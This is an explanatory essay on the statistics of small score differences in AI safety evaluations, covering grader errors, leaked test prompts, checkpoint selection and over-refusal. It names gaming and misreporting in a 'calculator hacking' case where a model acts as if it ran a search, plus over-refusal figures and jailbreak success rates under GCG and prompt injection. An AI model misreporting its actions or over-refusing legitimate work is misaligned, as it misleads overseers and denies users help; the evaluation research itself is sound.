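Published comparisons with human labels show that a grader's accuracy depends heavily on the answers it labels. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, annotators labeled 500 responses without knowing the model, the defense or the automatic grader's label. The grader flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones, which gives a specificity of 0.86 and a sensitivity of 0.98. The sample was stratified, so these rates may not hold for responses in general. A grader with a specificity of 0.86 on ordinary refusals would flag 14% of the safe answers, so it could not produce scores near 0.99.

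The paper argues that the true benefit of its defense is, if anything, larger than reported, because nearly all the grader's errors are false alarms. This follows if false alarms are equally common with and without the defense, but not if the defense changes the style of the answers in a way that affects the grader.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests whether giving a model a memory of earlier tasks makes it less safe. The grader agreed with a human annotator on 95.5% of responses without memory but only 86.8% of responses with memory. In the responses with memory, it labeled 112 safe responses unsafe and missed 2 unsafe ones, so a comparison based on its raw labels would exaggerate the risk from memory.

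*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. It tested four safety graders against 6,642 human labels of answers to jailbreaks and direct harmful requests. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the answers. On direct requests, one grader correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

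These figures don't apply to a typical refusal evaluation. People labeled only answers that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to grade. People considered 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts are consistent with 22%.) The study is good evidence that automatic flags need checking, particularly after a jailbreak.

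Using several graders only partly solves the problem. For some kinds of request in the same study, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. On answers that three graders had all mislabeled, the fourth grader's accuracy was well below chance.

People also disagree with each other. Three annotators labeled 997 responses for *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow research ethics, and each pair agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of them. Agreement was lowest when the prompt hid its purpose. In *MUSE* (2026), on one of the boundaries between response categories, two people agreed with each other no better than the grader agreed with a person (a kappa of 0.56 against 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The comparison between people used only 50 responses, so chance could easily explain which kappa was higher.

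Labelers should disagree less often in a test where nearly every answer is a clear refusal, but the few answers that decide a difference of 0.001 are likely to include borderline ones. A team can have several people label them and take the majority, but the "true" rate then depends on those people and their written instructions.

### Errors in prompts and settings

Grading is only the last step of an evaluation. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines the whole process, mostly for jailbreaks, and measures some of its errors.

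Public test sets typically have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use a subset, sometimes as few as 40. More prompts would reduce the random error, but not the bias from ambiguous prompts. Beyer and colleagues give the example of AdvBench, which includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some jurisdictions. A model whose developer allows an answer then scores worse than one whose developer forbids it, even if both models follow their developers' policies perfectly.

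Technical settings can also change the result. Beyer and colleagues ran one jailbreak method, GCG, on 100 prompts against Llama 3.1 8B and varied details such as the numerical precision and the template that formats the conversation. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of the prompts with a system message (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and on 47% without one. Against a Llama 2 model, mishandling a single whitespace token reduced the attack's success from 91% to 63%. With 100 prompts, chance could explain some of the smaller gaps, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 percentage points. A larger prompt set would not remove the effect of the whitespace error, because the error affects every prompt.

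The way models generate answers introduces another bias. Most studies of jailbreaks use greedy decoding, while chat products usually sample their answers. A model that looks safe under greedy decoding can give harmful answers in a substantial fraction of cases when it samples.

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used graders on 5,269,564 answers from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. The attack success rates from the two graders differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 points for particular models. With so many answers, chance can't explain gaps of this size. At least one grader was often wrong, but the comparison can't show which was closer to the truth because it had no human labels.

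They did have human results for a comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests:

| Labels | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grader | 0.875 | 0.789 | 0.004 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

The automatic grader underrated both models, Claude by 11 points and o1 by 4.5. Grading error therefore accounted for most of o1's highly significant lead, which shrank from 8.6 points to 2. The p-values are approximate because Beyer and colleagues estimated the automatic scores from a chart and used a test for independent samples. They add that the wider conclusions of the original study, by OpenAI researchers, still hold because it also used larger internal test sets.

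They advise checking at least a small sample by hand, for example 100 answers, for every new attack or defense. A hundred answers are enough to detect a bias of ten points but far too few for a difference of 0.001, because even 100 correct labels in a row are compatible with an error rate of 3%.

### Scores from different releases

If a developer's revised policy permits one answer in 1,000 that the old policy counted as unsafe, the safe-response rate rises by 0.001 even though the model and its answers haven't changed. OpenAI's warning against comparing scores across system cards therefore doesn't apply to the older models' scores in the new card's table.

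OpenAI's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, show how much a scoring rule can matter. Starting with the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI adjusted the scores for length, because long answers have more chances to earn points. Of the five models in the table, GPT-5.1 has the highest score without the adjustment (64.2) and the lowest with it (50.9), although the answers are the same. OpenAI also updated its implementation of the test and recalculated the older models' scores, so the table compares all five on the same basis.

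Mistakes in running a test can have the same effect as a change in its rules. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench values because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

The older model may also have changed. OpenAI notes that its comparison values for earlier models can come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so the GPT-5.4 in a new table may not be the version tested for the original system card.

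### Test prompts that leak into training

A model's training data may include the test prompts, because developers collect text from the web and many safety prompts are public. If the model has learned to refuse those particular prompts, its score overstates how safely it handles new ones. Suppose a model fails on 1% of unsafe prompts, and 100 of the 1,000 prompts in a test have leaked. If the model now refuses all 100, its expected failure rate on the test falls from 1% to 0.9%, which raises its score by 0.001 although it is no safer on any other prompt.

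Training on the format of a test can have a similar effect. Many automated jailbreaks try to make a model begin its answer with a set phrase such as "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a model trained to resist one such attack. It also resisted other attacks that aimed for the same phrases, but remained vulnerable to one that rewrites the request in ordinary language.

Leaks of test prompts into training data might even lower a score. Aithos' undated blog post *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* examines a published prompt that tempts a model into insider trading. The researchers wrote 200 rewordings of different lengths and sent each version to several models 100 times. With the published prompt, Llama 3.3 engaged in insider trading in more than 85% of runs and Qwen 3 in about 31%, but both almost never did so with much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never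 did so with any version.

Aithos suspects that the two models had seen the published prompt in training. The evidence is weak, because some older models, whose training data predates the prompt, also did worse on it than on much shorter or longer versions. The prompt's wording may just be unusually likely to cause failures. Whatever the cause, repeating a single prompt 100 times gave a precise failure rate that was badly wrong for other wordings of the same request.

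New, unpublished prompts are the best protection. For its test of known jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate Astra's training data. If the two attackers are about equally strong, comparing the scores on the two halves can show whether a model has learned to resist only the attacks it trained on.

### What a team can do

A team that wants to claim a small improvement should rerun the old model with the same prompts, policy, grader and settings as the new one. This requires keeping the old model's exact checkpoint. A rerun removes the effects of changes to the evaluation between releases, but not grading errors that affect one model's answers more than the other's.

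To find the grader's errors, people should read every answer on which the two models appear to differ. Suppose two models with failure rates of 0.010 and 0.009 answer the same 10,000 prompts and truly differ on 50. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.995 and independent errors would label the two answers differently on about 155 prompts, but only about 45 of those differences would be real. Similarly, in Kadadekar's study of batch sizes, 17 of 63 candidate changes were real. One person could read both answers to all 155 prompts in a few days and remove most of the false differences. Some errors will remain on prompts where both answers received the same label, so the team should also read a random sample of those.

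The people who label the answers shouldn't know which model wrote each one or what label the automatic grader gave it. The team can remove the model names, shuffle the answers and have the same people label both models' answers under the same written rules. Even then, a model's style may reveal its identity. Style can also mislead an automatic grader that isn't given the models' names. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. A team can test its own grader by rewording some safe answers in the other model's style and checking whether the labels change.

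## Picking the best of many results

A team that calculates many differences and reports the largest one will usually overstate it, even if the grader makes no mistakes. Each score may be as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of several scores tends to be too high by chance.

### Testing many categories

Suppose we compare two equally safe models in nine categories of unsafe prompts. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which is a significant result when there is no true difference. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95⁹ = 0.63, so the chance of at least one is 37%. Five equally safe models make ten pairs, so there are 90 tests and an average of 4.5 false alarms. The exact McNemar test gives somewhat fewer because its actual false alarm rate is below the nominal 5%.

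There are three common corrections:

- Bonferroni divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 ÷ 9 = 0.0056. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%.
- Holm sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 9, the next with 0.05 ÷ 8 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences.
- Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i ÷ 9, finds the last one that passes, and accepts it together with all smaller ones.

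Here are the thresholds for nine invented p-values:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0056, significant | 0.0056, significant | 0.0056, significant |
| 0.006 | 0.0056, no | 0.0063, significant | 0.0111, significant |
| 0.012 | 0.0056, no | 0.0071, no | 0.0167, significant |
| 0.020 | 0.0056, no | no (stopped) | 0.0222, significant |
| 0.041 | 0.0056, no | no (stopped) | 0.0278, no |
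| 0.18, 0.35, 0.62, 0.90 | 0.0056, no | no (stopped) | 0.0333 to 0.05, no |

Without a correction, five of the nine differences would count as significant. One remains significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. Bonferroni and Holm are valid regardless of how the tests are related, while the standard version of Benjamini-Hochberg assumes that they are independent or positively related.

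Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a difference of 0.001 even harder to establish. At the Bonferroni threshold, the exact McNemar test needs at least nine discordant prompts that all favor the same model, instead of the six needed without the correction. A lead of nine prompts is a difference of 0.001 only if the category has 9,000 prompts.

Large effects survive correction more easily. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) applied Holm to 48 comparisons, and 28 remained significant. Of its 12 combinations of model and task, 10 had a significant result before the correction and 9 after it. The one that lost significance depended on a borderline gain of 23 percentage points. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of attribution bias in language models, bases its claims on Benjamini-Hochberg and reports Holm as a stricter check. This approach is reasonable when a study has many results and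 no single one decides the conclusion.

### Pooled and hierarchical estimates

For testing whether a model is safer overall, one test on all the prompts together is better than nine corrected tests, one per category, because it uses more data and needs no correction. But it can hide a problem in one category. If nine categories have equal weight and the failure rate rises by 0.009 in one and stays the same in the others, the overall rate rises by only 0.001.

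A hierarchical model is a compromise. It estimates each category's difference from that category's own data and from the average of all categories, and it relies more on the average when the category's data are noisy. Suppose the overall difference is zero and the true differences vary between categories with a standard deviation of 0.005. One category shows a decline of 0.015 with a standard error of 0.010. Its own data then get a weight of

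0.005² ÷ (0.005² + 0.010²) = 0.2

and the estimated decline shrinks to 0.003. This works well when there are many small categories that probably behave alike. It works badly for a category that really does differ from the rest, because the model pulls its estimate towards the others. A developer should therefore test a category separately if failures there would be especially harmful.

Comparing many models raises the same issue. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes a random-effects model for analyzing all the scores at once, and shows that the usual paired test for two models is a special case.

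### When false alarms are better than misses

Corrections reduce false alarms by making tests less sensitive, which may be worse overall for a safety team looking for regressions. Suppose the failure rate in one category doubles from 1% to 2%, and each model answers its own 1,000 prompts in that category. The last column shows how often nine such tests would produce at least one false alarm if nothing had changed.

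| Rule for each category | Chance of detecting the regression | Chance of a false alarm in nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided test at 10% | 71% | 61% |
| Two-sided test at 5% | 45% | 37% |
| Two-sided test with Bonferroni | 18% | 5% |

With Bonferroni, the team would miss a doubling of the failure rate more than four times out of five. A false alarm might mean someone spends an afternoon reading answers, but a miss could expose users to a less safe model. The team can use the loose rule to decide which categories to investigate, then test those again on new prompts with a stricter rule. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer who wants to announce an improvement, because a false alarm would then benefit the developer and mislead everyone else.

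Strict rules for accepting changes can also block real improvements. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied systems in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better. On a question-classification task, two models were 7 and 12 percentage points less accurate when every change had to show a significant gain on a McNemar test than when any measured gain was accepted.

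### The best of ten checkpoints

A training run produces many checkpoints, and the team usually releases the one with the best scores. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true safe-response rate of 0.99, and the team tests each on 1,000 prompts. The standard error of each score is 0.0031. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks safer than it is by about

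1.54 × 0.0031 = 0.0048

The binomial distribution gives nearly the same answer. The best-scoring checkpoint has 5.5 failures on average instead of 10, an overstatement of 0.0045. Choosing the better of only two checkpoints adds about 0.0018, more than the difference of 0.001 that the team might want to report.

These figures assume that the errors in the ten scores are independent. If all checkpoints answer the same prompts, part of the error cancels, as in a paired comparison. With a correlation of r between the scores, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.7 would reduce it from 0.0048 to 0.0027.

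Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 and released the best. They calculated how large a lead the best of 27 variants needs to count as significant. It is the same lead that the best of 5 to 19 independent variants would need, depending on how similar the 27 are.

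Similarity between models is easy to overestimate. In one family of five models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 for the average of the two tests. One test had fewer than a tenth of the questions but contributed 91% of the random variation in that average. A refusal evaluation that gives small and large categories equal weight could have the same problem.

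Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the top-ranked model's score is overstated on 14 public leaderboards, which mostly measure ability. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how much the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. Rescaled to the full number of tasks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, so even the smallest was about 0.001. The estimate for the coding test SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 increases in its top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

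Keeping any checkpoint that scores higher than the current one has a similar effect, even if the team tests only one candidate at a time. A candidate that is truly less safe by one standard error of the difference, here 0.0043, will score higher about 16% of the time. When it does, it looks about 0.0023 safer on average, calculated with a formula from Hu and Tang.

### A second prompt set

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure it on another. Since the second set was not used to choose the checkpoint, the score on it is no more likely to be too high than too low. The old model should also answer the second set so the team can make a paired comparison.

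The team can use the second set for this purpose only once. If the result is disappointing and the team tries the runner-up on the same prompts, it is selecting on the second set too. The second set also shouldn't contain translations or rewordings of prompts from the first, because the lucky answers would then partly carry over.

Hu and Tang found that after up to 20 rounds of selection on the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions the system had never used. With 256 questions for selection, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A second set therefore removes the bias from selection, but it usually needs tens of thousands of prompts to detect a difference of 0.001.

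When no new prompts are available, a statistical correction can reduce the overstatement in the winner's score. Xu and colleagues checked theirs by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The winner's scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.73 points. The remaining error is still seven times as large as a difference of 0.001, or 0.1 points. Enlarging the prompt set also reduces the overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

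The same bias arises when developers choose between system prompts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for good prompts for eleven models and found that the best prompt's score exceeded their reference value by 1 to 3 points on average. This gap probably overstates the bias, because the reference is close to a plain average over all the shortlisted prompts, and the best prompt may really be better than average.

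A second prompt set doesn't correct for a biased grader. If the grader scores short refusals too high, the team will tend to select a checkpoint that writes them, and the same grader will also score that checkpoint too high on the second set.

### Significant results from weak tests

Reporting only significant differences also selects lucky results. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two errors that this causes. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign. A Type M error is an estimate of the wrong magnitude. The exaggeration ratio measures Type M error as the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

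Take a true difference of 0.001, from 0.990 to 0.991, with 1,000 separate prompts per model and therefore a standard error of 0.0043. The difference is 0.23 standard errors. With Φ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, the chance of a significant result in each direction is

right direction: 1 − Φ(1.96 − 0.23) = 4.2%

wrong direction: Φ(−1.96 − 0.23) = 1.4%

The power is the sum of these two probabilities, about 6%, and a quarter of all significant results would favor the less safe model. Any significant estimate must also exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.0085, which is more than eight times the true difference. The next table shows how these problems shrink as the test gets larger.

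| Prompts per model | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.0085 | 10 times | 25% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 0.0027 | 3.3 times | 3% |
| 50,000 | 37% | 0.0012 | 1.6 times | below 0.1% |
| 148,000 | 80% | 0.0007 | 1.1 times | almost none |

A significant result from the smallest of these tests might show a large gap, perhaps 2 failures against 10. Most of that gap is luck if other evidence suggests that such changes to training usually improve the rate by about 0.001.

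Gelman and Carlin give an example with almost the same numbers. A survey found that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Based on research on election campaigns, Gelman and Carlin judged that a true difference of 2 points was at the upper end of the plausible range. With a true difference of that size, the power would be 6%, and a significant estimate would have a 24% chance of having the wrong sign and would exaggerate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average.

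They also consider a true effect of 0.001 on a rate near 50% and conclude that a study would need more than 500,000 people per group, but their formula gives 2 million per group. With 500,000 per group, the standard error would be 0.001, as large as the effect.

The calculation depends on the assumed true difference, which has to come from outside the test. If the team uses its own significant estimate of 0.0085, the test will wrongly seem to have had reasonable power. Larger evaluations of similar changes are a better source, and when there are none, the team can try a range of values.

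Statisticians disagree about how useful these measures are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they don't help researchers design studies or interpret results, and recommends testing against a minimum effect and adjusting estimates for bias instead. In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) writes that he wouldn't usually use them himself because he doesn't want to summarize data by statistical significance. Even if both objections are right, a significant result from a test with 6% power is no more trustworthy.

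### What to fix beforehand

A team can prevent most of these problems by writing down a few decisions before it sees any results. The first is the main metric, including the prompt set, the grader and the way of averaging. Two graders, three prompt sets and two ways of averaging give twelve versions of the result, and at least one may well show a gain of 0.001. The team can still report the others, as long as it tells readers which one it chose in advance.

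The plan should also state which new checkpoint will be compared with which old model, and whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. If the team will choose the checkpoint by its scores, the plan should give the number of candidates and the prompts the team will use to choose among them. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number of candidates and for a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any scores. Similar information would be useful in a system card.

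The number of runs matters because a team that repeats an evaluation until the new model comes out ahead will eventually get such a run. If the team planned five runs, the result is the average of all five, including any in which the new model did worse.

A stopping rule sets when a team will stop collecting data. Suppose the team adds new prompts in equal batches, tests after each batch and stops as soon as p is below 0.05. For two equally safe models, the chance of a false alarm is 8% with two batches, 14% with five and 19% with ten. The simplest rule is to fix the number of prompts and test once at the end.

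Some tests allow a team to check the results at any time. Hu and Tang describe one called PACE, which works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the new model at each discordant prompt, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the models are equally safe, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Because the team can check at any time, PACE requires stronger evidence. The new model needs eight wins in a row to reach 20, whereas five are enough for a one-sided exact test at a fixed sample size. The 5% limit assumes that the team chose the model beforehand and uses new prompts.

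Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses and design in a dated plan before the first run of their main study, and listed their later deviations from it. In a follow-up experiment, they planned four runs per condition to test whether a larger selection set reduces the overstatement. The p-values for the two tasks were 0.12 and 0.69. They then added four more runs per condition, and the combined p-values fell to 0.010 and 0.033. They labeled these p-values exploratory because they had decided to continue after seeing the first results, and had chosen how to combine the two stages only after both were finished.

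## How much a change of 0.001 matters in practice

Suppose a team has ruled out chance, grading errors and selective reporting, and its new model really is safer by 0.001. The gain could still matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how often the old model failed, how many unsafe prompts users send, how often attackers try again and how harmful the remaining failures are.

### Absolute, relative and standardized sizes

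Besides the absolute and relative size of a difference, researchers often report a standardized effect size, which rescales the difference so that readers can compare results from different studies. The usual one for two proportions is Cohen's h:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

| | 0.500 to 0.501 | 0.990 to 0.991 | 0.998 to 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 unsafe prompts | 500 to 499 | 10 to 9 | 2 to 1 |
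| Absolute change | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Relative fall in failures | 0.2% | 10% | 50% |
| Relative rise in safe answers | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Cohen's h | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.026 |

All three changes prevent one unsafe answer per 1,000 unsafe prompts, so anyone who counts unsafe answers should value them equally. The relative changes differ by a factor of 250 and also depend on whether the developer counts safe or unsafe answers. Going from 0.998 to 0.999 halves the number of unsafe answers but increases the number of safe answers by only 0.1%.

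A relative figure can make a difference of a few events look large. Anthropic (2026) reports that an automated prompt injection attack succeeded in 0.18% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 0.07% against the newer Claude Fable 5.1. That is a fall of about 0.001, or a relative fall of 60%, but the attack succeeded only 5 times against Opus 5 and twice against Fable 5.1, in 2,800 attempts on each. Anthropic calls the two models comparable.

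Cohen's h has the opposite problem of understating improvements when failures are rare. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling values of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so by his labels, halving the failure rate from 0.002 to 0.001 is negligible. A model that fails on 1% of unsafe prompts would reach only h = 0.20 if training removed every failure, so no improvement can count as even small for a model that starts below about 1%.

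The labels fit badly because h mainly describes how hard a difference is to detect. The arcsine stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where rates fluctuate less, so two differences with the same h take about the same number of prompts to detect. An h of 0.010 corresponds to the 148,000 prompts per model calculated earlier for 0.990 against 0.991, and an h of 0.026 to the 23,500 for 0.998 against 0.999. The formula doesn't account for the harm done when a model gives someone instructions for a weapon. Cohen meant his labels for behavioral research that had no better way to judge the size of an effect. A safety team can usually do better by estimating how many unsafe answers a change would prevent.

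### Rates on user traffic

Most user prompts are harmless, so failures are much rarer among all answers than among answers to unsafe prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs on representative traffic would not violate the harassment policy. That leaves a failure rate of 0.0466%, or 46.6 per 100,000 outputs.

A change of 0.001 is 100 per 100,000, more than twice GPT-5.4's entire failure rate on this measure. The model couldn't improve by 0.001 even with no failures, and getting worse by 0.001 would more than triple its failures. On OpenAI's challenging harassment prompts, where the same model scored 0.790, a change of 0.001 is about half a percent of the failures.

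*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the method behind the estimate. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model and removes information that identifies the users. It keeps each conversation only up to the sampled message. The new model writes the next answer, and a grader labels that answer for each kind of violation. The share of violations is the forecast for the new model. After the release, OpenAI can check the forecast by labeling a sample of real conversations with the same grader.

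Williams and colleagues' forecast for harassment in GPT-5.4 was too low. They revised their method after the system card came out and, before looking at the real data, set a new forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 turns. The rate they measured after the release was 63.4. The forecast used roughly 200,000 conversations and the measurement used 700,000, so chance would typically account for a gap of about 5, but the actual gap was 27. The error is only 0.00027 in absolute terms, but the real rate was 1.7 times the forecast.

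Part of the forecast error comes from differences between the simulation and the live product. To measure this part, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own production traffic again and compared the results with its original behavior. The mismatch caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Without the mismatch, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the sampling software in the test and in production, which they say they have since fixed.

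The traffic changes too. For a typical category, the violation rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. The sample also excludes business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

OpenAI's estimates don't show that GPT-5.5 violates the harassment policy more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns might violate the policy, 20% more than the 0.0466% for GPT-5.4. But it based the GPT-5.4 estimate on conversations with GPT-5.2, and the GPT-5.5 estimate on conversations with GPT-5.4. Users may have asked for different things, and earlier answers in a conversation influence later ones. OpenAI also warns of "sometimes significant biases" in these estimates. Williams and colleagues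 measured a rate of 0.063% for GPT-5.4 in real use, which is higher than either estimate.

Even without bias, small relative changes at such low rates are very hard to detect. With separate samples, detecting a 10% change from 0.0466% takes about 3.2 million turns per model. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four models combined. Detecting an increase of 0.001 would take only about 15,000 turns per model, because the increase is so large compared with the starting rate.

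OpenAI uses the forecasts mainly to look for large increases, and they are better suited to that. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between two models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues say they care less about absolute errors than about being wrong by a large factor, since that changes how much harm to expect. By that standard, a fall of 0.001 is minor if the rate starts at 0.010 but substantial if it starts at 0.002.

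### Whether test scores predict failures in use

A gain of 0.001 on a refusal evaluation is useful to ordinary users only if it carries over to their conversations. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's scores on challenging prompts with the rates they measured in production. Across 27 comparisons, nine categories for each of three model changes, the scores predicted the direction of change correctly 16 times. For the 13 larger changes, they predicted it correctly 7 times, about what chance would give.

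| Category, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 turns in production |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.8 to 4.6 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% to 2.9% | 24.9 to 15.9 |
| Harassment | 19.0% to 21.0% | 56.0 to 63.4 |

GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on nonviolent wrongdoing, but it failed 11.4 times per 100,000 turns in production, only slightly less often than GPT-5.2. (The GPT-5.5 card gives GPT-5.2 a failure rate of just 0.7% on this test, so the test or the model must have changed between the cards.) On extremism, both models had perfect scores, but the production failure rate rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, though the GPT-5.2 figure is based on only one or two conversations. In an earlier comparison, GPT-5.2 scored 2.7 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1 on challenging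 prompts for sexual content, but its production failure rate was two thirds higher.

The challenging prompts are still useful for checking whether a model has stopped making known mistakes, and they produce far more failures than a random sample of the same size. But if a model can score several percentage points better on such a test and still give users more unsafe answers, a difference of 0.001 is almost no evidence that users will see fewer of them.

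### The cost in over-refusal

Training that makes a model more cautious often makes it refuse more harmless requests too. Suppose that out of a million prompts, 1,000 are unsafe and 999,000 are harmless. Lowering the failure rate by 0.001 prevents one unsafe answer, while raising the over-refusal rate by 0.001 makes the model refuse 999 more harmless requests.

Let s be the share of unsafe prompts, Δf the fall in the failure rate and Δr the rise in over-refusal. The exchange is worthwhile only if one unsafe answer does more harm than this number of needless refusals:

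break-even number = (1 − s) × Δr ÷ (s × Δf)

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 99.78% of requests that violate Anthropic's policy, compared with 98.87% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Its failure rate is therefore lower by 0.0091 and its over-refusal rate higher by 0.0018.

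| Share of unsafe prompts | Break-even if both rates change by 0.001 | Break-even for Opus 4.5 against Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 198 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 1,978 |

On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, Opus 4.5 looks like a clear improvement, because it avoids five failures for each extra refusal. If one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, the model adds 198 extra refusals for each failure it avoids. That may still be worthwhile when the failure would be help with a chemical weapon, but probably isn't when it would be a crude joke.

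However, the last column overstates the effect on ordinary users. Anthropic's harmless requests all involve sensitive subjects, and a model is much less likely to refuse help with a spreadsheet. If only 2% of harmless prompts were about such subjects and the models never refused the others, the break-even number of 198 would fall to about 4. A developer needs to know how often these borderline requests occur in its own traffic before it can weigh the two scores.

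In the same card, the over-refusal rate rose by exactly 0.001, from 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.23% for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic describes as a minor uptick. The increase was probably real, since the margins were ±0.03 percentage points for each model and the rate rose in all six languages tested. Almost all of it came from extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. The rate there rose from 0.08% to 0.27%, compared with 0.17% to 0.18% in the standard mode. Anthropic traced the extra refusals mainly to legitimate questions about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Most users probably didn't notice the change, but the extra refusals in extended thinking could be a real nuisance for someone who works on human trafficking.

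Sometimes one model is better on both safety and helpfulness, so a developer can prefer it without deciding how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one unsafe answer. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models and is also more helpful on legitimate ones.

### Attackers who keep trying

An ordinary user may ask once and give up, but an attacker can send a hundred versions of a request and needs only one of them to work. If each try succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

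1 − (1 − q)^k

| Tries | q = 0.010 | q = 0.009 | q = 0.002 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 60% | 18% | 10% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 86% | 63% |

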